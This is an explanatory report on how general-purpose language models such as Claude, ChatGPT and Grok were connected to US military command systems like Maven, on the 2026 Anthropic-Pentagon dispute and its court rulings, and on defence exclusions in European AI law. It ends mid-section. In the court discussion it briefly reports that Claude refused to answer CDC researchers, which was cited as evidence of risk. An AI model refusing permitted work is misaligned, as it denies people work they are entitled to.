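# Why International AI Risk Agreements Leave Open Who Governs AI in Military Command

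## How general-purpose AI reaches military command

General-purpose AI means AI models that can do many tasks rather than one. The best-known kind is the large language model, a program that learns from enormous quantities of text to answer questions, summarise documents and write code. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on such models. Their makers sell them mainly to civilian customers, but since 2024 the United States has also been connecting them to the systems its armed forces use to gather intelligence, plan operations and give orders.

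Over the same years, states, companies and scientists have signed a series of international texts on the dangers of AI, most of which exclude military uses or do not address them. Diplomats discuss military AI in separate forums, but mostly in relation to weapons that select their own targets and the decision to launch nuclear weapons. A language model that helps a staff officer compile a target list falls under neither topic, and it is hard to name an agreement that covers it.

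### The terms

Command and control is the military name for the people, procedures and systems through which a commander receives information, decides and gives orders. Armies had it long before they had computers. Coupling is the connection of a general-purpose AI model to command and control, so that the model's output informs, shapes or carries out military decisions. For example, an officer who works from a list of targets sorted by a model is using the product of a coupling, even if the officer does not know that a model sorted it. A sailor's use of a chatbot to tidy up a leave request does not count as coupling, because the output plays no part in a military decision.

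A decision-support system is software that sorts information, proposes targets or recommends actions to a human who formally decides. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that the US government has used nearly the same definition at the United Nations. A drone that finds a tank and dives into it unaided is an autonomous weapon, while software that finds the same tank and puts it at the top of a list for a captain to approve is decision support, even if the captain approves everything on the list.

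Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of warning sensors, communication links and procedures through which a government controls its nuclear weapons and orders their use. Its rules are far stricter than those for the rest of military command and control, and in the United States only the president can give the order. Diplomacy has focused mostly on NC3, but the coupling of general-purpose AI to military command has gone furthest in non-nuclear systems.

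### From the developer to the commander

The US military's Maven Smart System is the best documented case. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to apply AI to drone footage that its analysts had no time to watch. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. The fullest public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents, so some of it is the vendor's description of its own product. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written reports on one map. At US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024. By September 2026 it had more than 100,000 users, according to a Pentagon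 official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

The chain begins with the developer that trains the model, in this case Anthropic. A developer can set terms of use, test the model for dangerous behaviour before release, or decline to sell it. Anthropic's terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons led to its dispute with the Pentagon in 2026. Governments can also put duties on developers. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, objected that almost no existing model reached that threshold, so military uses already under way escaped the duty. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A legislature could write a similar duty into law and base it on how a model is used instead of its size.

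Next, a contractor builds the model into a command platform. Palantir does this through a software layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. Commercial customers pick a language model from a catalogue, but the choice on classified networks was much narrower. According to CSIS, Anthropic was the first leading developer to get its models onto those networks. Through this layer, Maven's users can ask questions about documents they have uploaded, set up assistants that draw on their organisation's data, and build new functions around a language model without writing code. People familiar with the matter told Reuters in March 2026 that Palantir had built parts of Maven using prompts and workflows made with Claude, and would have to rebuild some of the software to change supplier. CNA carried the report as *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*. The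 contractor also makes rules through its design choices, since its engineers decide which tools a model may call, what the system logs, and when a person must approve the next step.

The armed force then connects the platform to its own data and networks. In September 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said his department would adopt commercial models and customise them with its own data (Defense One, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026). Software needs an authority to test and an authority to operate before it can run on Pentagon networks. Stanley called these approvals a bottleneck. He said getting an authority to operate could take 18 months from start to finish, and his office is trying out AI to speed up the process. Such approvals chiefly concern network security, but a defence ministry could also ask at this stage how often the model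 errs on old imagery, which databases it may read, and whether it may send anything to a weapon.

A memo can change who holds that gate. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg moved oversight of Maven from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to Stanley's office, handed future contracting to the Army and made Maven a permanent programme in the budget, according to The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*. Congress also has influence here, since it can attach conditions to the $2.3 billion the Pentagon has requested for Maven and a companion system for fiscal 2027.

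NATO bought Maven for its European headquarters in 2025, but the head of Germany's cyber command ruled out a German purchase because he found it unthinkable to give a private firm's employees access to the national military database. In response to such concerns, Palantir executive Louis Mosley told Reuters that customers keep full operational control and that neither the company nor the US government can switch the system off remotely. Both positions appear in TVN24's Polish report *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*.

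An officer at the end of the chain acts on the output. CSIS describes the Pentagon's public demonstrations, in which a computer-vision model draws a yellow box around an object in live video and the officer selects the object. Maven then compares the aircraft or other weapons within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel. The officer picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

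Little of that requires a language model. Computer vision came first, and militaries train or tune it for one narrow job. Sean Batir, once Maven's chief technology officer at the geospatial agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that general-purpose language models help analysts interpret what an enemy intends, develop courses of action and find patterns across thousands of detections. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a republished BBC report of October 2026, cites sources who say that Maven's data went into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets, and that officials often used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors. An anonymous official in Manson's book says language models brought a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision,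 though nobody outside the programme can check that figure.

Armed forces usually require human approval at this last step. A ministry could also require reports of incidents in which the software misled someone. An international body could ask states to share those reports or agree with them on a minimum standard for approval, but it has no authority over any part of the chain unless states grant it.

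Claude supplied Maven's language functions into 2026, but accounts differ on when it stopped. In March Stanley confirmed that US forces were using Anthropic's products in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The same month, a Marine Corps colonel told Rozouvan and Barton, in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, that his service would not use Claude in Maven. In September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago", according to Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Yet the BBC's sources said the military was still using Claude around the end of September, including in operations against Iran, and the Pentagon did not announce that it had stopped until 5 October.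 Both accounts could be true if the later users reached Claude outside Maven, though the BBC's sources described Claude as embedded in Maven. By 13 October Palantir's chief technology officer was also calling the replacement complete, according to Stan (2026), *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. Michael said that Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT liked it much better than Anthropic's model, and that they found xAI's Grok far faster than either. He is a party to the dispute, so his praise is weak evidence, but it does establish which models had reached Maven users.

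### Why a model is harder to place than a weapon

People who draft arms treaties are used to objects with one purpose and a settled design, but a language model has many purposes, most of them civilian. By the end of August 2026 the Pentagon had brought in ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, which TechRadar's *Pentagon rolls out ChatGPT and Grok built for 'warfighter needs'* presents as tailored versions of products the public already uses. Two years earlier, Khlaaf and colleagues described how commercial laboratories and armed forces take a general model and train it further on military data. They complained that policy had focused on whether models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and had ignored intelligence and targeting, where AI was already in use. They thought military systems might need to be kept entirely separate from commercial models, but the Pentagon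 has done the opposite. Regulating this is difficult because a rule on the model also binds hospitals and schools, and a rule on the military use requires someone to inspect a classified network. There are examples outside the United States too, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues list a Chinese army model, ChatBIT, among the command systems that developers have demonstrated.

The models inside a military system can also change after the system is approved. In 2026, Palantir replaced the language models inside Maven, while Maven kept its name, budget and users. Testers could infer little about Grok's mistakes from what they had learned about Claude's. Even an unchanged model can perform worse as conditions diverge from its training data. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that models which advise commanders may drift in ways their operators cannot detect, and that a targeting model trained in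 forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. They base these warnings on the known behaviour of such models, not on error data from Maven.

AI's influence on military decisions is the hardest part to trace. On 28 February 2026, at the start of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab and killed 123 children, according to a Bloomberg account relayed in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not linked to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied on Palantir's Maven system to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.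 Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding its deficiencies.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when, and no public evidence contradicts him. His statement leaves open how much the software influenced the decision. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, but as of 23 October the Pentagon had not published its inquiry, as EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) notes. Outsiders cannot tell whether a language model handled the site. The first error was an ordinary clerical one that could have killed the same children even if the war had been planned on paper.

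US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, an average of one every 86 seconds and ten times what CSIS says was possible before Maven. Planners had presumably prepared many of the targets in advance, and many officers shared the work. Still, in exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had drawn on more than 2,000 staff. CSIS says Maven can speed up targeting without losing rigour, but gives no error rate to support this. The Pentagon is paying for Maven to reduce the number of people needed per target. With fewer people, a human's approval of a strike is weak evidence that anyone examined it closely.

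### What the law already requires

The law of armed conflict applies to every attack, whatever tools the attacker used to plan it. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, take precautions beforehand, and call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, places the duty to verify a target on those who "plan or decide upon" an attack. This covers both the staff officer who works from a software recommendation and the commander who signs. The United States has never ratified the protocol but accepts the basic principles as customary law. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime without relying on any rule about AI. However, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, writes that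 the Pentagon is reportedly using AI to evaluate whether strikes in Iran are legal, so legal judgement itself may be moving into the software.

Those duties apply to particular attacks. Article 36 of the same protocol applies earlier, when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts its own review and need not publish the result. The United States, which is not a party to the protocol, reviews new weapons under Pentagon policy.

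Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 covers decision support. Those who say it does not rely on the ordinary sense of the words. They argue that software that ranks targets injures nobody until a person fires a weapon, and that armies do not send maps, binoculars or staff handbooks for weapons review. An expert manual on air and missile warfare from 2009 defines means of warfare as weapons, weapon systems or platforms that a force employs for the purposes of attack, and a program that summarises reports does not fit that definition well. Other lawyers reply that "means or method" must add something to "weapon", and that a system which changes what an army hits, and how fast, has changed its method of warfare.

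Maven has features that support each side's argument. The screen on which an officer picks an aircraft and orders the strike looks very much like part of a weapon system, while the one-page brief for a general looks like office work, although it may have more influence on what the general attacks. If lawyers do review such a system, they have to decide whether to examine the language model, the platform or one function of it, and whether to repeat the review when the supplier changes the model. The International Committee of the Red Cross advised states in its 2006 guide to these reviews to re-examine a weapon after modifying it, but the drafters had in mind equipment that changes every few years.

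Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose stricter oversight for any system that depends on modern AI, carries the risks specific to it, and contributes to decisions or advice on lethal force, with or without a human in charge. This test would avoid the dispute over the word "weapon". It would cover Maven's targeting functions but not a tool that only schedules truck repairs. No state has to accept the test, so each defence ministry still decides for itself whether Article 36 covers its command software.

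## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 there was no treaty on command software and no agreed reading of Article 36, so the most specific limits on how the US military could use a language model came from the companies that sold the models. Anthropic's terms for defence customers ruled out two uses. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop both limits, and when the company refused, the government tried to shut it out of all defence work.

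### The contracts and the two refusals

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California is the best record of how the dispute began. In it, Judge Rita Lin set out the facts that neither side contested. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, also used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through contractors' platforms. In July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

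Claude Gov had looser terms than the public product. By January 2026 they allowed users to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. From the start, the terms had prohibited using Claude Gov for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not check or enforce compliance, because it cannot see the military's prompts and cannot alter a model or switch it off after delivery. The model records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic has no access to the scores.

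In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began negotiating over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing the Pentagon and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy in a memo instructing officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. A supplier that accepts this clause can no longer use the contract to rule out lawful uses for which it considers its model unfit. The remaining limits come from the law and from policy that the Pentagon writes itself.

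In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive gave a different reason for each refusal (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that fully autonomous weapons may one day be critical to national defence, but that today's models are too unreliable to power them, and that the Pentagon had not accepted his offer of joint research to improve reliability. On surveillance, he argued that the law was out of date. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a capable model could assemble them into a picture of any person's life. Because the conduct he feared was largely legal, a promise to stay within the law would not prevent it.

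Neither refusal concerned the use of models in military command. In the same statement, Amodei listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's existing military uses and objected to none of them. As far as the court record shows, Anthropic's terms allowed software that ranks targets for an officer's approval throughout the dispute.

### From ultimatum to blacklist

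On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply it. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

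At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal letter reached the company on 4 March. That morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the talks, emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying "I think we are very close here."

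A supply-chain risk designation lets the Pentagon keep a supplier out of its sensitive systems. Michael had set out the case against Anthropic in a four-page memo on 2 March. He warned that the company could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, a claim the government later stopped pressing. He objected that Anthropic's terms would restrict the Pentagon more than the law does, and that the company had grown hostile in the press. He also complained that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation. He later said in a declaration that this referred to a remark an Anthropic executive made to a software vendor.

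### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled for the company on 27 August. The statute before her concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and she held that Anthropic did not meet the definition. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it due process. She added that the Pentagon could still choose another vendor.

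The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, handled the second designation, made under a 2018 supply-chain law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court declined to suspend the designation in April, heard the case in May and ruled for the government on 25 September. The vote was two to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the 2018 law covers risks from "any person", so the majority did not need to find a hostile motive. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this law, too, required malicious intent.

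Two incidents weighed heavily with the majority, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Claude had refused to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and Anthropic had supposedly said that a military operation would breach its terms. Lin had reviewed both incidents and found little of substance in either. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Lin's order also records as undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to the operation.

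The appeals court also concluded that the designation followed from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had nothing to do with its public advocacy. The same panel's April order, which appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), had already named a refusal by the company as the impetus. This part of the ruling has the widest consequences for other suppliers. If it stands, the Pentagon can respond to a vendor's limit on use by excluding the vendor from its contracts and its contractors' supply chains, a much harsher step than buying from someone else. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic made a similar complaint when it asked for a rehearing.

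Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the judges would probably grant it, because the full court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Both rulings apply in the meantime, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government needed only one win. The California injunction blocks the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors, while the Washington ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Anthropic from its own contracts.

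Winning a rehearing would not put Claude back into Maven, where the Pentagon has already replaced it. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk, and that its terms prohibited "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. His description of the terms is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's undisputed offer to drop everything except its two limits, though he may have meant the earlier terms.

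### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of the blacklisting. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) names three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI also published extracts from the contract, which are weaker than the red lines suggest.

The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", which is essentially what Anthropic had refused. The models may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, but the clause prohibits nothing where no such rule exists. The limit on high-stakes decisions likewise applies only where law, regulation or policy requires a human to approve them. An officer can approve a list of targets compiled by ChatGPT without breaking either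 clause.

The original text ruled out "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. On 2 March, after public criticism, the parties added wording that prohibits intentional domestic surveillance, including through purchased personal data, the practice Amodei had complained about. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The Intercept (2026) found OpenAI's shifting account of these terms more worrying than reassuring.

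The Decoder noted that everyone was asking why the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that it had rejected from Anthropic. Michael's memo partly answers this. He objected to terms that went beyond the law, and OpenAI's weapons clause mostly refers back to the law and the Pentagon's own policy. His objection explains the surveillance wording less well. If buying such data is legal, as Amodei maintained, then the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI a limit close to one for which it had just blacklisted Anthropic.

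The published extracts do not specify who settles disagreements over what the terms mean. The Pentagon is the first to interpret its own policies. OpenAI's influence is mostly technical. It supplies the models only through the cloud, runs and updates the filters around them, and keeps engineers with security clearances involved. It can also terminate the contract if the Pentagon breaches it. On paper, this gives OpenAI far more power to detect and block particular uses than Anthropic had. That is odd, because the Pentagon's original complaint was about a supplier interfering during an operation.

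OpenAI also argues that a model in the cloud cannot power a fully autonomous weapon, because the weapon would need the model on board. That may be true of a drone that has lost its radio link, but keeping the model in the cloud does not restrict command software, which staff officers use over a network.

OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the standards in force at signing, even if the law or policy later changes. The published wording only partly supports this. It gives a version date for one document, the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, but the clause on human control refers to law, regulation and policy without any date. Unpublished sections may settle this. If they don't, and the Pentagon loosens its directive, each party could claim in good faith that the contract supports its own reading, and outsiders could not tell which was right.

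### Who should decide

The government's case rests on democratic authority, since voters elect the president and Congress but not the head of an AI company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying the department had no interest in either of the disputed uses, so by its own account it was fighting for a principle. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, made the argument more carefully for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. He objects to a vendor supplying a critical system while reserving control over lawful uses of it, because commanders then cannot be sure what they have.

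Michael's best evidence for this is a meeting on 4 December 2025. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. No commander could accept that during an attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy, but a policy that requires a phone call for each exception comes close to the veto Hegseth described.

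Anthropic bases its case on its knowledge of its product. In January Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from understanding the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing how the military runs its operations. An engine maker can state the altitude above which its engine may fail without commanding the air force. In a second statement, *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that operational decisions belong to the military and that his two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

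The argument that Anthropic knows its model best is convincing for weapons and much weaker for surveillance. Anthropic knows better than anyone how often Claude makes mistakes, but it has no special competence to decide how far a state may watch its citizens. Elected officials have a better claim to decide that, although Amodei's complaint was that Congress had not yet done so.

At the May hearing in Washington, the judges unintentionally supported both sides' arguments. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable. Unpredictability is a reason to distrust a supplier, but it is also Anthropic's reason for keeping the model away from autonomous weapons. The government conceded in California that Claude is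 no riskier than any other black-box model, so replacing it with ChatGPT or Grok does not remove the problem.

Some critics do not want either side to decide alone. Chesterman (2026), a law professor in Singapore, argues in the review essay *Architecture Without an Architect* that a few private firms make many of the most consequential decisions about advanced AI, including its safeguards, while states keep formidable powers over those firms. He worries that the firms and states have no common plan. He mentions the Pentagon dispute only in passing, but it illustrates his point. An under secretary and a chief executive spent three months exchanging drafts on surveillance and lethal force, and no legislature took part. Retired senior officers, civil liberties groups and employees of OpenAI and Google later filed briefs in Washington supporting Anthropic, though opposing the blacklisting does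 not necessarily mean wanting Anthropic to write the rules.

### What a contract can and cannot govern

Contracts have advantages for governing military AI. The parties can tailor the terms to a particular model, apply them on classified networks that no international inspector will enter, and change them quickly. For example, OpenAI and the Pentagon amended their contract within three days of announcing it.

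But a contract binds only its parties. Anthropic's usage policy bound the contractors that ran the platforms, and the officers using them may never have read it. Enforcement is also weak, because a supplier that cannot see how customers use its model has to rely on rumours or ask. When an Anthropic executive asked a vendor about an operation, the Pentagon cited the inquiry as evidence of risk. OpenAI can see more of how its models are used, but its stated remedy for a breach is to terminate the contract, which would also end its influence.

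The public knows some of these terms only because OpenAI released extracts to answer its critics and because the litigation revealed much of what is known about Anthropic's terms. There would be no such record for a supplier that neither published its terms nor sued.

A competitor can also make a supplier's limit irrelevant by offering to work without it. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had other vendors, and by October he had shown that he could do without Claude. A supplier's restriction therefore protects people only while the supplier is hard to replace or its rivals insist on the same restriction. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every laboratory, which might have made them a common minimum.

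These contracts give other governments almost no assurance. A planner in Beijing cannot read the full text, take a breach to court or count on hearing about an amendment, so even a strict limit in an American contract would give China no solid reason to restrain its own forces.

### The American rules

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is the main US policy on autonomy in weapons. The version of 25 January 2023, which OpenAI's contract cites, requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon does not require a person to approve each attack, but it does require realistic testing. Senior officials must also review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases.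 OpenAI's contract depends on some rule requiring "human control", and the Pentagon could argue that a duty to allow appropriate human judgment is not the same as a requirement for human control.

The directive covers weapon systems, so it does not apply to software that drafts a campaign plan. Its application to target ranking is less clear, because its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that point out targets to an operator and rank them, but only as part of a weapon system. It is uncertain whether Maven's strike screen is part of one, and lawyers face the same question under Article 36. Public debate has also focused mostly on weapons. For example, Congress's researchers titled their briefing on the dispute *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

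The US procurement statute that Lin applied protects "national security systems", a term whose definition includes systems used for "command and control of military forces". But the statute is meant to protect those systems from sabotage, and it gives officers no standard for how far to rely on a model's output.

In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced bills on human responsibility in defense systems. Unlike the existing arrangements, legislation could apply the same limit to every supplier, so the Pentagon could not avoid the limit by changing vendors. It would also bind the defense secretary, who can rewrite a directive without asking Congress.

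## European AI law and its defence exclusions

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, binds every company selling AI in the EU market but excludes military use. In the same year, the Council of Europe, a separate organisation of 46 states, opened for signature a treaty on AI that excludes national defence. Both exclusions are explicit, and the drafters gave reasons for them.

### What the AI Act excludes

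Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems "where and in so far" someone sells, installs or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", according to *Article 2 Scope*, a copy of the article as amended in 2026. This holds whether that someone is an army or a contractor, and whether or not anyone modified the system first. The article also excludes systems that nobody has put on the EU market but whose output someone in the EU uses only for those purposes, such as software that runs in the United States and compiles a target list for an officer in Belgium.

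The words "in so far" tie the exclusion to a system's purpose instead of its type of technology. Recital 24, in the preamble, applies this to systems with several purposes. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties. In the text published by the Council of the EU, a company that sells one system for both civilian and military purposes has to comply with the Act, but an army's use of that system is still excluded. An army's use of a purely civilian system is also excluded, whether or not the army modifies it. The Act does apply when a military system is used for civilian purposes. If a relief agency borrows an army's planning software to distribute food, the agency has to make sure that the software complies.

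### How the exclusion grew

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, excluded only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". Its preamble limited the exclusion to uses that fall under the EU's common foreign and security policy. Slovenia, which chaired the member states' negotiations in the second half of 2021, proposed adding national security to the exclusion. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil liberties group, reproduces both versions in *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, which it wrote during the negotiations and which seven other organisations endorsed.

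The Parliament, the member states and the Commission agreed the final wording in their closing talks, according to the legal website Verfassungsblog. It added "defence" and the phrases about modification and the type of entity. ECNL had complained that the earlier text left open whether the Act would cover a private firm that developed a military system on its own initiative. Under the final text, the Act does not cover such a firm as long as it sells the system only for military use.

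ECNL fought hardest over national security. It feared that governments would invoke national security to use surveillance tools that the Act otherwise prohibits, and it cited facial recognition and the Pegasus spyware as examples. It wanted to narrow rather than delete the military exclusion, and its amendment still exempted military operations under the common foreign and security policy. ECNL did not discuss command software. The advocates who paid closest attention to the clause were worried about what police and intelligence services would do to people inside Europe.

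EU legislators amended Article 2 of the AI Act in 2026 but left its defence exclusion unchanged. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which simplified the Act and postponed parts of it, replaced two paragraphs of the article and added another. The regulation dates from 8 July, more than four months after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, but its purpose was to reduce costs for business, not to reconsider military AI.

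### Who has the power to regulate

Recital 24 justifies the exclusion mainly by competence, meaning the legal power to make rules on a subject. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of member states. For military uses, the recital adds that defence policy is subject to public international law, which it calls the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force and other military activities. This leaves command software to a body of law in which lawyers still disagree about whether Article 36 weapons reviews cover decision support.

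The competence argument is weaker than it looks, because the EU's Court of Justice held in *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 judgment on telecoms surveillance, that a state cannot escape EU law merely by declaring that a measure protects national security. Vogiatzoglou explains in *The AI Act National Security Exception* that the court treats what a government does by itself as outside EU law, but applies EU law once a state imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law touches. A future ruling could therefore bring the exclusion into line with the court's earlier cases.

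That distinction matters for general-purpose AI because private companies build the models. Article 4(2) is a good reason for the EU not to tell a general staff how to plan a campaign, but a much weaker reason to exempt the company that sells the staff its software. The EU already regulates how member states buy defence equipment and export goods with both civilian and military uses, so it can regulate defence trade without commanding armies. The drafters could have kept some duties on suppliers, such as documenting a system's known errors, and left the system's use to the member states.

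### Security and defence in the Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe (2024) opened the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. States that ratify it must keep their own uses of AI consistent with these principles and address the risks from private uses. The convention treats national security differently from national defence.

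Under Article 3(2), a state "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though it may choose to. This exemption is given on the understanding that those activities will comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the state's democratic institutions. Article 3(4) reads in full: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." It gives states no option to apply the convention to these matters and attaches no conditions.

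An intelligence agency that uses a language model to search intercepted messages for a terrorist plot comes under the convention's national security paragraph, while a general staff that uses the same model to plan an offensive comes under the defence paragraph. The convention defines neither "national security" nor "defence", so a military intelligence service that does both kinds of work could argue for whichever paragraph suits it.

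An explanatory report, also from the Council of Europe (2024), records the drafters' reasoning but is not an authoritative interpretation of the convention. In a long paragraph on national security, it states that measures that interfere with human rights need a basis in law and, where the relevant treaties apply, must be necessary and proportionate. It also states that systems with several uses stay under the convention to the extent that their other uses are unrelated to national security. The report covers defence in two sentences. It explains that the drafters took the wording from Article 1(d) of the Council of Europe's Statute, its founding treaty of 1949, which places national defence outside the organisation's remit, and adds that international law still covers military AI.

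The defence exclusion predates the use of computers in command posts, and the drafters could leave out military AI without deciding that it was harmless. But the Statute has not kept all Council of Europe treaties from applying to armed forces. In 2011, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Al-Skeini* that Britain had to investigate killings of civilians by its soldiers in Iraq under the European Convention on Human Rights, which is also a Council of Europe treaty. The drafters of the AI convention could have followed that example by omitting any mention of defence and leaving the courts to decide how far the treaty reached, but they chose to copy the Statute's exclusion.

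### A model bought for military planning

The AI Act is harder to apply to a general-purpose model than to a finished product. Suppose an American company sells a language model across the EU, and a European defence ministry buys it to help staff officers plan operations. The ministry trains the model further on its own exercise reports, and a contractor builds it into a planning tool.

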